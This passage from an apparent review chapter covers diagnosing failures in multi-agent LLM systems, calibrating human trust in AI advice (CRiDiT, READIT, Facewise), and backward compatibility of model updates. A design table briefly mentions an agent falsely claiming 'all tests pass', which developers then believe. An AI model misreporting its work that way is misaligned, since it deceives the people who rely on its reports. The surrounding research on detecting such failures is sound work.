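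Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better language models alone will not prevent all of these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. This is plausible and matches what accident investigators find in human organisations. But models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the mix of failures may have changed.

A taxonomy helps an investigator describe a failure but not locate it. The Who&When benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), tests whether software can locate failures. It contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent and step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. It measures how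 often software names the right step (step accuracy) and the right agent (agent accuracy).

In the price comparison, software that traced the failure to the searcher's work at step 2 would identify the right agent but the wrong step. Identifying the agent is easier, since a random guess would be right one time in four, versus one in 12 for the step. But a designer usually needs the step, because knowing only that the searcher failed does not show whether it chose a bad source or misread a good one.

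*StepFinder* (2026) describes language models' results at identifying the agent responsible for a failure as promising, but considers the models too inaccurate at finding the step and too expensive to run. One difficulty is that failed runs often finish without any error message, as *MAESTRO* (2026) reports. It also reports that language models given the same material can identify different causes, which is another reason to check automated judges by hand, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did.

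The definition also poses a problem. Saying that step 4 caused the failure means that the run would have succeeded if the searcher had copied the right price, and nobody can read that directly from a log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that an investigator has to correct the step and run the system again to find out.

One rerun is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The investigator would have to restart the system many times from step 4, with and without the correction. If 16 of 20 corrected runs succeeded and only 3 of 20 uncorrected ones did, the wrong price would be a convincing cause. If the figures were 9 and 8, the investigator should look for another cause. The reruns also need a separate copy of everything the agents can change, or the agents could send the same emails or place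 the same orders 40 times.

Even when careful testing identifies the step that caused a failure, that step may not be the best place for a repair. Correcting step 4 would have prevented this failure, but so would a checker that compared the table with the original web page, and that checker might also catch other wrong prices. Leveson's warning against singling out a root cause applies here. The designer needs to know where the error began and which later agents had the information to catch it.

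## Revising the design from observed interactions

After designers have traced a failure and identified which people or components could have caught it, they still have to decide what to change and find out whether the change helps. They usually work in a cycle of observing people and automation at work, diagnosing a problem, changing the design and testing it again.

The vehicle task shows why diagnosis should be a separate step. With the fuller display, students accepted more good advice but did not reject more bad advice. They may have read the final scores from the bars without comparing them with the map, or they may have noticed the missing rain but got the sum wrong. Marking the conditions the Recommender counted on the map would help with the first problem, and a control for adding the rain would help with the second. To tell which problem operators have, the designer could ask them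 to click on any condition the Recommender has missed. Operators who rarely click on the rain haven't noticed the omission, while those who click on it and still choose the wrong vehicle need help with the arithmetic.

Other patterns also suggest a likely cause and a change worth trying:

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Change to try | What the next test should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators accept more good advice but just as much bad advice | They read the software's conclusion without checking what went into it | Mark the counted conditions on the map | More bad advice rejected, with no loss of good advice |
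| Operators watch the automation's display and neglect their other work | The software may hand a job back at any moment | Let the operator decide on handoffs, or give a warning first | Less time on the display, with no more missed faults |
| Operators reject most advice marked "low confidence", good and bad alike | The label is easy to act on but doesn't identify the errors | Show the reason for the low confidence | Better discrimination among the low-confidence cases |
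| Developers believe a false "all tests pass" | The message comes from the agent, not from the test program | Show the test program's output beside the claim | Fewer false claims accepted |
| Trust ratings rise but decisions don't improve | The display looks thorough but doesn't help people find errors | Replace general information with evidence about the current case | Trust that differs between good and bad advice |
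| Decisions get worse just after a software update | The new version fails where users had learned to trust the old one | Limit new errors, or show users where the versions differ | Fewer mistakes in the cases that changed |

A good test can also reveal a wrong diagnosis. Marks on the map should help operators spot bad advice when the Recommender leaves out the rain, but not when it counts the rain and adds the wrong number of minutes for it. If operators reject more bad advice of both kinds, the marks may have just made them more suspicious, in which case they will probably reject more good advice too. The designer also needs a group that keeps the old display during the new test, because operators improve with practice whatever is on the screen.

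### A chatbot that estimates trust as it runs

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot meant to run this cycle during a conversation. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, five in each field. Without their knowledge, a researcher sometimes changed the language model's instructions to plant a flaw, correct one or add an explanation.

The software keeps two estimates, both from 0 to 1. To estimate the system's trustworthiness, it divides a total weight of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided" based on the evidence, then adds the trustworthy share to half the undecided share. Every session began with 0.85 trustworthy and 0.15 undecided, which gives 0.925, the language model's score on a general benchmark called MMLU. The score then changed only when an observer entered an event, such as a planted flaw, and rated its severity. If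 new evidence conflicts with old, the formula divides the conflicting weight between the two sides in proportion to their strength, so a serious flaw still affects the score of a system with a good record.

The initial estimate of the user's trust comes from a questionnaire. After each chatbot answer, the user accepts or rejects it and rates their own confidence, the answer's reliability and predictability, and how critical the task is. The decision to accept or reject has about 85% of the weight in updating the estimate, and the ratings have the rest.

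The software then calculates the signed trust gap and classifies the user as overtrusting or distrusting if the gap exceeds a threshold in either direction. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring so that the software would react sooner when the stakes were higher. For overtrust, the screen displays advice to check the output, and the planned response is to explain the system's limits. For distrust, the screen displays a message that the system generally performs well, and the planned response is to correct a flaw or explain more.

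One participant with no legal background began the legal task with a trust score of 0.658, which was 0.267 below the system's trustworthiness score (a gap of −0.267). A planted flaw lowered the trustworthiness score to 0.730. The participant's trust then rose to 0.876, and the gap became +0.146. A second flaw lowered trustworthiness to 0.492 and widened the gap to +0.384. At the next step, trust fell to 0.650, which reduced the gap to +0.158. But the software records a flaw before the user sees the answer and records the user's reaction only afterwards, so even a user who spots every flaw immediately would seem to overtrust the system for one step.

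The 15 sessions produced 144 logged steps. Trust did not change after 16 of the 25 drops in trustworthiness. When an on-screen warning about overtrust was the only intervention, trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. These users may have missed the flaws, or they may have noticed them and given the same ratings out of habit. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) addresses this ambiguity. It reanalyses 7,200 trials from 240 people to separate learning about the AI from inertia in the expectations people report.

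### Three departures and five new requirements

Ding and colleagues found three places where the running software departed from what they had designed it to do.

The software opened all 15 sessions with a verdict of distrust, although the participants had reported a fairly strong intention to trust the chatbot, averaging 5.0 out of 7. The verdict came from the starting score of 0.925, which measures general knowledge rather than skill at the task. The message that goes with this verdict could do harm because it encourages newcomers to rely on a system that may be poor at their task. Ding and colleagues now require the software to start from evidence about that kind of task, or to give no verdict until it has enough such evidence.

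The thresholds also failed to make the software react most often in the legal task. It reacted on 64% of legal steps, 69% of hiring steps and 82% of financial steps, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller. Overall it reacted on 103 of the 144 steps, and users soon learn to ignore an alarm that is on almost three-quarters of the time. The new requirement is to set the trigger relative to the usual size of the gaps or to the uncertainty in the estimates. This would mean fewer alarms, but if nearly everyone overtrusted the system, large gaps would be usual and the software might not react to them.

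The third departure concerns the responses. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six steps where the user was overtrusting, while explanations that added context narrowed it on only one step in four. Ding and colleagues therefore want the software to use corrections for overtrust and explanations for distrust.

The evidence for this change is weak. The original plan called for explanations of the system's limits, but the researcher gave one to an overtrusting user only once, and it narrowed the gap. Corrections narrowed the gap because the observer counted each one as evidence of trustworthiness, which automatically raised the trustworthiness score. They improved the answer but did not necessarily make the user better at judging it. The researcher had also planted the flaws, so they were easy to correct. A chatbot that could find its own flaws should fix them regardless of how much the user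 trusts it.

The software should also collect evidence automatically and distinguish its own faults from a user's badly worded request. It should record what went into each estimate, along with the time and type of every intervention. Keeping these records is the most far-reaching change, because researchers cannot tell from a gap of +0.2 alone whether the user trusts the system too much or the software has underrated it. To find out, they need tasks with known answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses such tasks. People decide alone, see the AI's advice, revise their decision, learn who was right and then rate their trust from 0 to 10.

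A study this small can show that the software runs and where its rules misfire, which is all Ding and colleagues claim, but not that acting on the gap improves anyone's calibration or decisions. The six successful corrections would be compatible with a true success rate of about 61% even if they had been independent trials. After the start, the trustworthiness score depended entirely on the observers' judgement, so the "gap" compares a user's trust with a researcher's opinion. Researchers also chose when to intervene, and 8 of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a fall in trust, when trust might have recovered anyway. Participants could see both estimates on the screen, which may have influenced their ratings.

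### A second cycle, for intelligence analysts

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower cycle that people carry out themselves, a nine-step procedure for designing decision aids. The researchers tried it on READIT, a program that summarises large collections of text for intelligence analysts. They evaluated the design with the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST, unrelated to the taxonomy of agent failures with the same abbreviation), a checklist adapted from the US intelligence community's standards for written analysis. People use it to rate a system from poor to excellent on nine criteria, such as whether it identifies its sources, conveys uncertainty and considers alternatives.

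A design team first decides what the aid should do and what rating it should reach on each criterion. The team then invents features, combines them into mock-ups and asks outsiders to rate the mock-ups. It revises or drops the weak designs and turns the others into working prototypes. People use and rate these prototypes, and the team then decides whether to repeat the process.

To test the procedure, Cohen and colleagues mocked up two versions of READIT 1.0, a tool for monitoring social media. The rich version aimed for "excellent" on every criterion and the bare version for "fair". Forty-three people recruited online each watched a guided tour of one version, and those who saw the rich version rated it higher on eight of the nine criteria and trusted it more. The team dropped READIT 1.0 anyway, because it had no suitable data and feedback from stakeholders and pilot participants suggested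 that the tool could not become a credible prototype. By starting with mock-ups, the team avoided building the wrong program, though the favourable ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

READIT 2.0 searches fictional news reports for signs of a terrorist plot. Its rich version adds a chart of topic clusters, the original documents and a page about the technology. The team tested it with 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security, who had about an hour to identify the threat and write a 250-word report.

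*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts with the rich version trusted READIT's purpose more than analysts with the bare version did, at 4.09 out of 7 compared with 2.77. But their reports scored lower on average, at 2.82 compared with 3.33. This difference is not statistically reliable. With only 11 and 12 analysts in the two groups, the true effect could be anywhere from about two points worse to one point better.

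Cohen and colleagues then concluded that READIT 2.0 had met its goals, and stopped revising it because they had built it for research. They acknowledge that higher trust ratings need not mean better performance. Yet their procedure sets a target rating for every criterion, but they only encourage designers to measure whether the aid improves people's decisions. If report quality had been a condition for stopping, the team would have had good reason to run another round with more analysts.

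### The danger of optimising trust ratings

A team that treats higher trust ratings as progress can make calibration worse. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time and users expect it to be right 65% of the time. A new display raises their expectation to 75%, which removes the average gap. The team sees the ratings rise and changes the display in the same way again, raising the expectation to 85%. Users now overtrust the system, and their average expectation is off by 10 percentage points, as it was at the start.

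Salehi and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with 146 US airport security officers. The officers used a program called Facewise, which judges whether an identity photo and a live photo show the same person. The rich version added the software's confidence, a check on the document's expiry date and a page of details. Officers who used it reported more trust on one of two questionnaires, averaging 4.62 out of 7 compared with 4.18. They took two seconds longer over each pair of photos. They were right 77% of the time compared with 75%, but this difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

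The software was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and over 95% of the easy ones. The officers saw equal numbers of each, so they would have been right about 78% of the time if they had accepted every answer. They did no better than that with either version. The higher trust may have been justified if officers had previously trusted the software too little, but it did not help them find its errors.

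Some features can raise trust without helping users judge a particular answer. In READIT 2.0, higher ratings for the page about the technology were associated with a larger rise in trust in the system's purpose than higher ratings for any other feature. This is a correlation among 23 people, but it makes sense that a description of the system would reassure them. The page is the same whether the current summary is right or wrong, so it can't improve resolution.

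The gap in a system like CRiDiT can have the same problem, because a team could shrink it by scoring the system's trustworthiness generously, without changing the system or its users. Designers can guard against this by measuring trustworthiness independently, for example as accuracy on tasks with known answers, and by counting how often people accept good and bad advice. They can also give some users a deliberately worse version in a safe setting. If those users trust it just as much, their trust ratings don't reflect the system's trustworthiness.

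### Why a better model can make a worse team

Sometimes the automation changes without any change to the display. Suppose a doctor uses a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and has learned over a year that it is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients. The doctor has no reason to start checking those predictions, and may make worse decisions than before even though the model is more accurate overall.

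Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give this example and define a compatibility score for updates. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, but the new one is right on only 70 of the original 80:

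| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. Another update could be just as accurate and score 1 if it kept all 80 old successes and added five new ones. Accuracy alone would not show that only the first update makes ten errors where users had no reason to expect them.

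Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with an online game in which people and an AI assistant inspect objects for defects. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They can instead use a flawless tool, but this earns nothing. The assistant makes errors in a pattern, such as always misjudging blue squares, which players can learn from the result of each round.

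The game's payments show what the update in the table would cost. A player who knows exactly when the old model fails accepts its 80 right answers per 100 cases and earns $3.20. If this player keeps the same habits after the update, 70 of the 80 accepted answers are right and 10 are wrong, so earnings fall by $2.00 to $1.20 ($2.80 minus $1.60). The 15 cases that the model now gets right earn nothing, because the player still sends them to the tool. A player who learns the new pattern earns $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update. At that rate, it takes 1,000 cases to make up for 100 played with old habits.

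In the experiment, an update halfway through 150 rounds raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players whose update introduced no new errors did better than players with no update, but those whose update introduced new errors did worse, even though their assistant was more accurate. Those whose performance dropped stabilized again as they learned the new pattern, but 75 rounds were probably too few to make up the loss. Players saw the result of every round, whereas a doctor may wait a month to find out whether a patient returns, so relearning at work could take much longer.

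Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors when a model is updated. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new version of a model that predicts deaths in hospital was better overall but had the lowest compatibility score, 0.40. The others ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. Most real updates probably change the data less, so they may be more compatible.

As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty to training:

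total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors where the old model was right

A larger λ makes the new model more compatible, but beyond a certain point makes it less accurate. The results showed that developers could often gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, because a new error does little harm in cases where the user never trusted the model. One version of the method improved the trade-off by 72% for one group of users but made it 21% worse for another.

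### Later work on updates

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, explains that a model left unchanged can become less accurate when the world no longer matches its training data, for instance when a hospital's patients change or new software records their details differently. An update may restore its accuracy, but users often can't tell how or why the model's behaviour has changed, which Hatherley calls update opacity. If two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both could get different diagnoses for identical patients and have no way to tell which is better.

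Hatherley considers compatibility a limited remedy, partly because the score depends on the cases used to calculate it. If a hospital's patients have changed, the cases the old model got right may no longer represent its current patients, and preserving those successes could hinder the improvements the hospital needs.

Another approach is to show users what has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct a software agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Each of five rounds of corrections produced a new version of the agent, which could be better or worse. Some participants learned only that the agent had been updated, and the new version automatically replaced the old one. Others watched the old and new agents side by side before choosing whether to adopt the new one. They saw both agents on the same board as before,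 on a random board, or on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

Seeing the board with the largest difference best helped people judge whether the update was an improvement, especially when the new agent was worse. It also counteracted their tendency to assume that their corrections had helped. The researchers could choose this board because they had an exact scoring rule, which a hospital would not have until it knew how patients fared. Showing only this board can also mislead people. If an update gained five points on one board and lost one point on each of ten others, they would see only the gain, although the update was harmful overall.

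### Could designers go by outcomes alone?

All of this assumes that designers improve a system by seeing how people and automation interact. They could instead build several versions, measure which one gets the best results and keep it, without asking why. The advantage is that this doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis. A designer who sees exactly how people use a display can still be wrong about what would help them. Cohen and colleagues, for example, had good reasons for every feature they added to READIT, but the analysts' reports did not improve.

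Outcome testing works well when versions are cheap to build, results arrive quickly, and failures are common and harmless. It becomes impractical when failures are rare. Suppose the current design leads to a serious error on one mission in 1,000 and a new one would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, a designer would need about 47,000 missions with each version. The designer could instead stage missions where the Recommender misses the rain and measure how many operators notice. If the new display raises that share from 40% to 60%, about 95 staged missions per version are enough. This smaller test is useful only if noticing the rain leads to better decisions, which the designer has to check separately.

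A single outcome score can also favour the wrong design, because the number of right decisions can rise while operators accept just as much bad advice. To see this, the designer has to separate good advice from bad, which requires a record of what the software proposed, what the operator chose and which of them was right. A designer who compares models just after an update could also reject one that would be better once users had adjusted, and the scores alone would not show whether users were still learning.

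Developers also learn little from outcomes about what to try next. In Bansal and colleagues' game, two updates with the same accuracy had opposite effects on players' earnings. A developer could choose between them from the earnings alone, but would need to see where the errors had moved to know how to train the next update. After the Tempe crash, the car's records showed that its software discarded an object's history, so Uber could fix the fault. No company could responsibly have looked for it by comparing how many people different versions killed on public roads.

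Visibility is therefore not necessary for every kind of iteration, since trial and error can improve a system that nobody understands. It is most useful for choosing which changes to try and for studying failures too rare or too harmful to count, but designers still need outcomes to judge whether a change worked. None of these studies directly compared a design team that saw full records of the interaction with one that saw only the scores.
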